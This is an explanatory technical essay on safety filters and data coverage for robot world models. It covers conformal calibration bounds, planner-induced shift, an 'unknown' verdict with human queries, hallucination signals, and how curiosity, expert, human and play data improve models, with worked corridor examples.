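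### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Several of these methods set their thresholds with conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to bound how often a decision goes wrong. UNISafe calibrates on familiar steps to limit false alarms. Calibrating on recorded dangers instead limits how many dangers the filter misses.

Call an action a hazard if the robot fails during it, or fails afterwards despite using the fallback. A classifier gives every proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses actions whose score reaches a threshold τ. The engineer collects the scores of n hazards that played no part in training and sets τ to the k-th smallest. If the next hazard comes from the same source as these n, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It gets past the filter only if it ranks among the lowest k, so

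P(filter accepts a hazard) ≤ k/(n + 1)

The bound holds for any classifier, even a bad one, although a bad classifier usually has to refuse many safe actions to meet it. But the bound requires recorded hazards. With the ledge at cell 20, 10,000 random episodes contain about 92 falls, so even if all of them go into calibration, the lowest miss rate the engineer can guarantee is 1/93, or 1.1 percent. With the ledge at cell 40, there are no recorded falls to rank.

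*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applied this method to 3,000 episodes of random actions. A ball rolls through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block, and the fallback is to brake. The paper used 598 calibration hazards and a target miss rate of 2 percent, so τ was the 11th smallest score and the bound on the miss rate was 11/599, or 1.8 percent. On new random episodes, the tested filters missed about 2 percent of hazards, as expected.

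They then ran the filters with a planner. The table compares a filter that uses the planner's own codes, one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, and one that receives the true positions of the ball and the block.

| Filter reads | Safe random actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's codes | 30% | 39% | 4% |
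| Separate safety encoder | 19% | 72% | 7% |
| True positions | 26% | 74% | 3% |

All three filters prevented most collisions, but the one that read the planner's codes nearly halved the number of goals reached. The figures for goals exclude runs in which the block made the goal unreachable. The planner's codes didn't record where the block was. The team made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter produced the same result for both scenes in every pair, so it could reject the hazardous action only by rejecting the safe one too.

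The 2 percent miss rate is also an average over all hazards. On the planner's codes, the filter missed 15 percent of the hazards that the block caused. It still met the overall target because most hazards involved the walls, which don't move.

### When the planner changes the hazards

The ranking argument assumes that the next hazard comes from the same source as the calibration hazards, a condition called exchangeability. A planner breaks this assumption by choosing its actions. In the maze, for example, each recorded action consists of five separate random pushes, which partly cancel out. The planner holds one push for all five steps, so its actions tend to move the ball faster than those in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to planned actions to future work.

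A filter's miss rate can rise sharply when a planner chooses the actions, even if every kind of hazard occurs in the recordings. Imagine that 98 of every 100 recorded hazards are clumsy ones, such as knocking over a mug from the starting position, and the filter catches them all. The other two occur during skilled movement, and the filter misses both, so its miss rate is 2 percent. A good planner might avoid 99 percent of the clumsy hazards but run into ten times as many hazards during skilled movement. That leaves about 21 hazards, of which the filter misses 20. With the same filter in the same world, the miss rate has risen from 2 to 95 percent.

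One proposed remedy is to weight each calibration example by how much more often it occurs under the new policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how hard these weights are to calculate in practice, particularly when states have many dimensions. Its own method starts from a policy already known to be safe. The weights also can't make up for missing examples, as would happen if no calibration episode reached cell 40.

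Another remedy is to widen the safety margin by the largest change in outcome that a policy change could cause. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) does this for a robot moving among other agents, whose paths can shift only by a limited amount when the robot changes its plan. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses similar problems that come from outside the robot, such as denser traffic or poor visibility. A limit on how much the outcome can change is plausible for pedestrians and cars, but much harder to justify at a ledge, where one more step causes a fall.

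### What caution costs after random training

In the corridor, 10,000 random episodes typically reach about cell 28, and the ledge is at cell 40. The model extends the rule for open floor to the unvisited cells, so a filter that uses its predictions gives every cell a positive V and lets the robot walk off the edge. A filter that counts every unvisited cell as a failure stops the robot at cell 28. That prevents the fall but also keeps the robot out of cells 29 to 39, which are safe.

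A calibrated threshold can be even stricter. Suppose uncertainty rises steadily with distance from the wall, and the engineer sets the threshold so that 95 percent of random episodes raise no alarm. About 4.8 percent of random episodes reach cell 16, so the filter stops the robot at cell 15.

| Filter | Farthest cell allowed | Safe cells forbidden | Result of a plan to walk to cell 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
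| Trusts the model everywhere | No limit | 0 | Falls |
| Counts unvisited cells as failures | 28 | 11 | Stops |
| Calibrated on 95% of random episodes | 15 | 24 | Stops |

The false alarm rate in the last row is below 5 percent for random episodes, as guaranteed. It is 100 percent for a plan to walk to cell 39 and stop, even though that plan is safe. The guarantee again applies only to the behaviour that produced the recordings.

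More random data would barely help. With ten times as many episodes, the farthest cell would typically be about 31 instead of 28.

A pessimistic filter keeps the robot off some of the floor in the corridor, but in the kitchen it would prevent most of the robot's useful tasks. It would treat lifting and carrying a mug as it treats the ledge, because the recordings contain hardly any examples of either. It would permit the aimless movements that are common in the recordings. Some of those are dangerous, but the recordings contain enough examples for the filter to distinguish them from the safe ones.

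These recordings fit a corridor with a ledge and one without equally well, so no threshold setting based on them can allow cell 39 and forbid cell 40.

### Adding a verdict of "unknown"

A filter that can only label actions "safe" or "unsafe" must label unfamiliar actions as one or the other. Nakamura and colleagues' filter in effect labels them safe whenever the model predicts a good outcome, while UNISafe labels them unsafe. Adding a third label, "unknown", separates dangers the model has learned about from a lack of data, so the system can respond differently to each.

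Say that a fall costs 1,000 points, giving up a task that was really safe costs 10, and having a person check the floor costs 1. If p is the probability that the next step leads to a fall, the expected costs are:

| Response to "unknown" | Expected cost | p = 0.01% | p = 20% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1,000p | 0.1 | 200 | 950 |
| Stop | 10(1 − p) | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Ask a person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

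Asking has the lowest expected penalty whenever p is between 0.1 and 90 percent. Nobody can determine p from the recordings, but the range is so wide that an engineer can often tell that p falls within it. A two-way filter can't ask, so at a p of 20 percent its expected penalty is at least 8 points, compared with 1 point for asking.

Asking a person for help becomes less practical if the robot asks too often. In the block-pulling task, UNISafe overrode more than one in three of the arm's actions. Some of those were known dangers, but a person who had to approve even half of the overridden actions would be doing much of the robot's work. The share of overridden actions would probably be higher after purely random training. Asking is more practical when one answer covers many later steps, such as confirming that the floor continues to the end of the corridor.

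Seo and colleagues describe a version of UNISafe that can also halt and ask for help. The robot uses the fallback if the proposed action is unsafe or unfamiliar, and halts if the fallback is unfamiliar too. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

This rule wouldn't help the corridor robot at cell 28. The fallback there is a step to the left, which the recordings cover well, so the robot would never halt. The filter would send it back, the planner would propose the same step to the right, and this could repeat indefinitely without anyone learning that the robot was stuck. For the robot to get help, the filter has to report that the proposed action is unknown, even when there is a safe alternative.

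Stopping can also be dangerous. The kitchen arm can usually stop with a mug in its gripper, but a two-legged robot in mid-stride will fall over, and a car may be in the path of a lorry. Every response except proceeding relies on a fallback that works from the robot's current state, and the evidence that it works also comes from data. Mootz and colleagues checked their brake in 2,500 simulated runs, and each time the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards. A robot that has only moved at random has hardly ever been running, so its data may contain little evidence about how well it can stop from a run.

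## Which data closes the gaps, and at what cost?

New data closes a gap if it contains the state-action pairs that later plans will use, and random actions are a slow way to collect them. An engineer can instead record experts, people at play, the planner's own attempts, or a robot that seeks out situations its model predicts badly. Closing most gaps takes time and labour, but collecting data on failures also requires letting them happen.

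### How a large model goes wrong

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) directly compares several kinds of data. Its dataset, MMBench2, holds 65,600 recordings, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks with walking robots, robot arms, mazes and arcade games. Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later tests. The actions in the recordings were random, chosen by expert policies with or without added noise, or entered by people at a keyboard.

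They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but doesn't match what happens, and they distinguish three kinds:

- In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder already misrepresents the current image. Shown an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- In an action-marginalised hallucination, the model predicts a plausible next image but ignores the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by swapping actions between recordings. If the prediction error hardly rises, the model wasn't using them.
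- In a scene-diverging hallucination, a rollout arrives at something impossible. In the game Pong, for example, a ball that has left the field jumps back into play.

Three signals help detect these errors without labels or an extra network. The first is ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, the difference between the predicted code ẑ and the code obtained by decoding ẑ into an image and encoding that image again. This model builds each prediction from noise in several steps, and the second signal is how much the prediction still changes in the later steps. The third is the spread among predictions made from different noise. Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion in the scene.

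On 9,000 sequences held out of training, each signal correlated at about −0.80 with rollout quality, so higher values went with worse predictions. These sequences came from the 200 training tasks, which makes the test easier than one on unfamiliar tasks. The amount of motion alone ranked a diverging scene above a normal one 93 percent of the time, about the same as the three signals, which did so 92 to 94 percent of the time. The signals had a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions, at 87 to 89 percent compared with 80 percent for motion. Like the predicted spread that MOPO uses, the third signal mixes the effects of chance and missing data.

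### Rebalancing the data already collected

Some gaps can be closed without new recordings. In MMBench2, an Atari episode lasts 1,000 steps and some robot-arm episodes last only 25, so the 20 largest tasks supply 26 percent of all frames and the 20 smallest supply 0.7 percent. Ordinary training samples evenly across frames, so very few of its samples come from the small tasks. Hansen and Wang continued training while sampling evenly across tasks, and the rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels.

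Decibels here measure how closely predicted images match real ones, and 3 more decibels mean about half the squared error. A gain of 0.88 decibels cuts the squared error by about 18 percent. The extra training time doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement, because the encoder and decoder's reconstructions didn't improve when they got the same extra training with ordinary sampling.

Giving failures extra weight makes the model overstate the risk of a spill, but sampling tasks equally often avoids this because it preserves the ratio of spills to safe outcomes within each task. Rebalancing still can't teach the model about a ledge that appears in none of the recordings.

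### Fifty recordings of each new task

Hansen and Wang collected 50 recordings for each of the ten tasks the model had never seen, using each of several methods, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each collection. The table compares the results. Rollout quality is measured relative to repeating the last real image, so a negative number means the model did worse than repeating that image. The planning score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from planning with CEM in the model. Acting at random without a model scores 0.118.

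| New data | Rollout quality (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No movement commands | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Random and expert data gave almost the same average rollout quality, but the planner did much better with expert data. Half of the test recordings came from experts and half from human play. On the expert half, the model trained on random data scored +1.74 and the model trained on expert data scored +2.64. On the human half, the model trained on random data scored higher, at +3.59 against +3.04. Planning to complete the task mostly requires good predictions near what an expert would do.

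Random data gave a lower planning score than no new data at all, which is harder to explain. Without new data, the model's squared error on these tasks was about 18 times that of a still picture, yet its planner scored 0.276. The planning score must therefore depend on something besides prediction quality. One possible factor is where the search starts. CEM here begins from a policy that imitates recorded actions and runs for only three rounds of 32 candidates, so a bad start is hard to correct. If fine-tuning also updated that policy, the policy would have learned aimless actions from random recordings and good ones from expert recordings. Some of expert data's lead would then come from better first guesses rather than a better world model.

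Chance may account for several of the gaps, because each score averages only 30 episodes, three per task. If episode scores on a task have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 0.08, which is larger than the 0.05 gap between random data and no new data. Hansen and Wang repeated the comparison on ten tasks from the original training set. On those tasks, the combined data scored 0.308, slightly below recordings in which the robot received no movement commands. Expert and human data beat random data on both sets of tasks, so that ordering is more believable than the rest.

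Much of what the model learned from the new recordings was how the tasks look. When the team fine-tuned the predictor but not the encoder on random data, rollout quality stayed at −11.29. The encoder from Wan 2.1, a general video model, rebuilt images from the unseen tasks far more accurately than the team's own encoder before fine-tuning, at 36.6 decibels against 17.3. An engineer may therefore be able to close a perceptual gap without recording the new task.

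Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their results support this for simulated tasks but leave open whether it holds for larger models or real robots. Poor coverage also isn't the only cause of bad plans, since adversarial training helped Parthasarathy and colleagues' planner without any new recordings.

### Curiosity

A curiosity-driven robot collects data where its model is uncertain. It can use the same uncertainty estimate as MOPO, but as a reward instead of a penalty.

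*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known version, Plan2Explore. Earlier agents scored the novelty of a place only after reaching it. In the corridor, such an agent has to reach cell 29 by chance before it can learn that the cell is worth visiting. Plan2Explore searches its world model for actions that should lead to something new, so it can head there directly. It explores without any reward, then adapts to several tasks with little or no further data. On simulated control tasks with camera images, it performed nearly as well as an agent that had access to the rewards.

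The curious agent in Hansen and Wang's comparison works in a similar way. It rolls out candidate plans 32 steps ahead, picks the one with the largest round-trip error, carries out 16 steps and plans again. Its planning score of 0.325 was about 90 percent of the score with expert or human data, and it needed neither an expert nor a human operator.

In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025), Savov, Kazemi and colleagues measured what a world model gains when an exploring agent replaces a random one. They first trained a model on random play in many platform games. For each of three games, they then collected 10,000 more sessions of random play and another 10,000 with an agent whose reward was the model's uncertainty about the next image. The table compares the model after fine-tuning on each set. Controllability is the drop in image quality when the model receives a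 random action instead of the real one, so a higher value means that the model's predictions depend more on the action.

| Game | Image quality, random agent (dB) | Image quality, exploring agent (dB) | Controllability, random agent (dB) | Controllability, exploring agent (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Island II | 27.82 | 33.61 | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Super Mario Bros | 34.85 | 37.77 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
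| Smurfs | 22.16 | 29.53 | 0.69 | 2.06 |

The largest gain, 7.4 decibels in Smurfs, corresponds to a reduction of about 80 percent in squared error. The exploring agent learned to move forward and get past obstacles, so it saw parts of the games that the random agent rarely reached. The test recordings came from agents trained to play well, which also reach those parts. Some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the later scenery, but the better controllability suggests that the model also learned more about the effects of actions.

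Curiosity-driven exploration misses the same errors as the uncertainty signal it relies on. If every model in an ensemble predicts open floor at cell 40, a curious robot has no reason to check, even if the prediction is wrong. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Action Verifier* that a model's uncertainty is least reliable in barely explored regions, where exploration depends on it most.

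One remedy is to add knowledge from videos without action labels. A network trained on these videos proposes plausible future scenes, and a second network, the inverse model, infers which action would lead to each scene. The world model then predicts the result of each action, and the robot carries out the one whose predicted result differs most from the proposed scene. Inferring an action is easier than predicting its result because the inverse model can ignore most of the scene. To infer how the arm moved, for example, it needs the position of the gripper but not the pattern of the tablecloth.

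Across nine simulated tasks, this method needed about half as much data as the alternatives, and policies trained with the resulting models did about 22 percent better. In a grid world, random collection too rarely included the moves that change an object, and collection guided by uncertainty was slow to start. The grid-world tests chose from a pool of 20,000 existing sequences, so they measured which recordings are informative without putting a robot at risk. In the corridor, a network trained on videos of falls might predict one at cell 40 if the camera shows the edge. The method would then send the robot off the ledge to check, because the two predictions differ most there.

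### Data for every possible task

Reward-free exploration theory quantifies how much data is enough when nobody has chosen the task yet. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the work into two phases. The robot first explores without rewards. An engineer may then name any number of reward functions, and a planner must use only the recordings to find a policy within ε of the best for each one.

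Their method works as follows for a world with S states, A actions and H steps per episode:

1. Pick a state and a time step, and invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time.
2. Run a standard learning algorithm on this reward to find policies that get there, and have them act at random once they arrive.
3. Repeat this for every state and time step.
4. Record many episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the whole collection.

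The recordings then cover every state that some policy can reach with at least a small probability δ. For those states, the coverage coefficient of any policy is at most 2SAH. The corridor with a ledge at cell 40 has 41 states (counting the fall), 2 actions and 50 steps, so the bound is 2 × 41 × 2 × 50 = 8,200. With random actions, the coefficient for the walk off the ledge was about 270 million.

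The number of exploration episodes grows as H⁵S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) raises this minimum to H³S²A/ε² for worlds whose rules may change from step to step, a rate that an existing method achieves.

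When the reward is known in advance, the number of episodes grows with S instead of S², so preparing for every task multiplies the number of episodes by S, which is 41 in the corridor. An engineer can avoid most of that increase by narrowing down the tasks. The 2026 paper shows that if the reward comes from a limited list, the main term falls to H³SA/ε².

The guarantee allows the method to miss rare accidents. The method can ignore states that no policy reaches with a probability of at least ε/(2SH²) and stay within ε, because those states hardly affect the average reward. With ε = 1 in the corridor, the recordings may never include an accident that happens in fewer than about one episode in 205,000, whatever the robot does.

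The theory also assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1. If the penalty for an accident is 1,000 times the largest reward for an ordinary step, the engineer has to divide all rewards by 1,000. The permitted error ε shrinks by the same factor, so the required number of episodes grows a millionfold. The theory also covers only worlds with countably many states, which excludes most robots with cameras.

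The method treats a failure like any other state. In the corridor, it would learn a policy for walking off the ledge and then repeat that walk to collect data.

### Data from the planner's own attempts

An engineer who does know the task can collect data where the planner goes. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why one fixed set of recordings so often falls short. For costs between 0 and 1, they show that the total cost of the learned policy exceeds that of any other policy π′ by at most

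½(C_learned + C_π′) × γe/(1 − γ)²

plus any loss from imperfect planning. Here e is the model's average error on the recordings, and each C is a coverage coefficient, one for the learned policy and one for π′.

The coefficient of π′ is unavoidable, because nobody can learn to match a policy that mostly visits states the data doesn't cover. The coefficient of the learned policy is a worse problem, because the engineer doesn't know before training which states that policy will visit. Ross and Bagnell note that for a single batch of data, the safest choice is often to sample all states and actions evenly. The amount of data this requires grows with the size of the world, and collecting it usually requires a simulator that can start in any state.

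They propose collecting the data in rounds:

1. Fit a model to all the data so far, and use it to plan a policy.
2. Collect new data, half of it from a fixed exploration source and half by running the current policy.
3. Add the new data to the old and start again.

Half of each new batch comes from the current policy, so each state-action pair is at least half as common in the batch as under the policy. The policy's coverage coefficient for the new data is therefore at most 2. The next model produces a different policy, so one round isn't enough. Over many rounds, the guarantee no longer depends on C_learned, but it still requires a type of model that can fit the combined data well.

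The half of the data that comes from the policy's own runs corrects predictions that are too optimistic. When the model is too pessimistic about a place, the planner avoids it, so only the half from the exploration source can correct the error. Ross and Bagnell suggest using expert demonstrations or runs of an existing policy as that source. Random actions would be a poor choice for a distant goal, because C_π′ would remain very large.

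In the corridor, the first model predicts open floor at cell 40, so the planner sends the robot there and it falls. The next model trains on a recording of the ledge. With random actions, it would take 150 million episodes to have an even chance of recording one fall. Chen and colleagues' agents, which recovered after about 6 percent of new data, benefited from the same kind of correction. But this method requires running into an overlooked danger to collect data on it. Ross and Bagnell tested it on aerobatics with a simulated helicopter, where a crash does no damage.

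### What a recorded failure costs

To record a failure, somebody or something has to cause it. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a certain movement spills the mug. If the true probability is p, then n attempts produce np spills on average, with a typical variation of about √(np). The relative error of the estimate is therefore

√(np)/np = 1/√(np)

or one divided by the square root of the number of spills. Four spills give the rate to within about 50 percent, and 100 spills to within about 10 percent. If the movement spills once in 1,000 attempts, 100 spills take 100,000 attempts. Random actions would take far longer still, because few of them are this movement. Better exploration removes that waste, but the estimate still costs 100 spills.

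A robot may need only one fall to learn about a ledge, because the result is the same every time. A dangerous skill such as running probably involves several kinds of falls, and the robot has to experience each kind at least once.

Hansen and Wang, Savov and colleagues, and Liu, Feng and colleagues all worked in simulators or games, so their results show how much exploration improves a model but not how much damage it would cause on a physical robot. Engineers can limit the damage from each failure in several ways, but each leaves something out of the data.

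| Source of failures | Cost of one failure | What the recordings may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Computer time | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Padded or reversible set-up | Clearing up | Differences between the substitute and the real thing |
| Supervised near-failures | A person's time, and an occasional real failure | The failure itself |
| Autonomous play within limits | Little, if the limits hold | Anything the limits prevent |

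A simulator can start the robot at the edge of the ledge and let it fall a million times. This provides outside knowledge that random recordings lack, but only as far as the simulator's programmers got the physics right. If they modelled the mug as a solid block, the world model will learn when the mug tips but not when water slops over the rim. Real recordings can correct such errors, and Li and colleagues' walking robot did best when a fifth of its data was real. But real data without failures can't show whether the simulated failures are accurate.

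In a padded or reversible set-up, the failure is real but does little harm. Nakamura and colleagues used sweets instead of a liquid, and Seo and colleagues used a Jenga tower that a person can rebuild. Padding the surroundings usually hurts the model's accuracy less than changing the object does. A foam mat under the table changes what happens after the mug falls off, which hardly matters to a filter that only has to predict the fall. An empty plastic mug is lighter than a full china one and slides and tips differently, so the model would learn the wrong limits. Even a small difference can matter a lot, as when the filter that learned from Skittles bags failed on stiffer M&M's bags.

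To collect near-failure data, a person tilts the mug almost to the tipping point, or stands by to stop the robot before it goes too far. This works well when the danger builds up gradually. As a block tilts, the force pushing it back upright weakens steadily and reaches zero at the tipping point, so measurements taken a few degrees short of that angle show roughly where it is. The danger at a ledge is abrupt, since the floor at cell 39 is as firm as at cell 5. A near-failure there helps only if the edge is visible to the camera and the model has already learned from other data what happens past an edge.

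### Thirty hours of unattended play

*PlayWorld* describes a robot arm that collects its own data, including accidents. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, suggests a small task for the objects on the table, such as putting the carrot in the bowl. A second network, already trained to follow plain-language instructions, moves the arm. The first model also varies the wording of the instructions, because an unusual verb or description often makes the arm do something slightly different. The arm played with a few household objects, two blocks and a towel for 30 hours in total, running unattended for up to eight hours at a time.

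Two simple measures kept data collection running. Limits on each joint prevented drastic movements, and when an object drifted towards the edge of the arm's reach, the next instruction was to bring it back. The team considered sending the arm where the world model's predictions were most uncertain but decided against it. They would have had to update the model constantly, and each update would have changed the exploration signal, making the robot harder to monitor and keep safe.

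To test the data, the team fine-tuned the same video model on different recordings and compared its predictions with more than 500 real clips from over 20 policies. The numbers below measure the visual difference between predicted and real images, so lower is better.

| What the clip shows | Human demonstrations, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
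| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Object slides | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Object slips | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Object deforms | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

With six hours of each, play data hardly changed the predictions of successes but reduced the error on missed grasps by 18 percent and on collisions by 14 percent. Increasing the play data fivefold helped most with predicting successes and didn't improve predictions of collisions. Most of the extra hours showed movements much like those already recorded. When the team gradually shifted training towards recordings that looked least like successful demonstrations, the collision error fell to 0.072.

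The model trained on play also predicted the success rates of 18 policies, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the rates on the real arm. The models trained on human data tended to predict success where the real arm failed. When the team tried to improve a policy inside the model trained on demonstrations, the policy exploited such errors and its success rate on the real arm fell.

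Human play gave the worst predictions of policy success in this study, although it was among the best sources in Hansen and Wang's. Both results make sense if data helps most when it resembles what the model is later used for. The policies in the *PlayWorld* tests probably moved the robot more like the network that collected the robot's play data than like a person with a controller. A robot that starts with only random actions has no such network, so this method depends on skills that somebody has already taught a robot elsewhere.

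The failures in these recordings are also mild. The safety limits that allow the arm to run unattended overnight prevent violent movements that could damage it or hurt somebody, so the model gets no examples of what those movements do.
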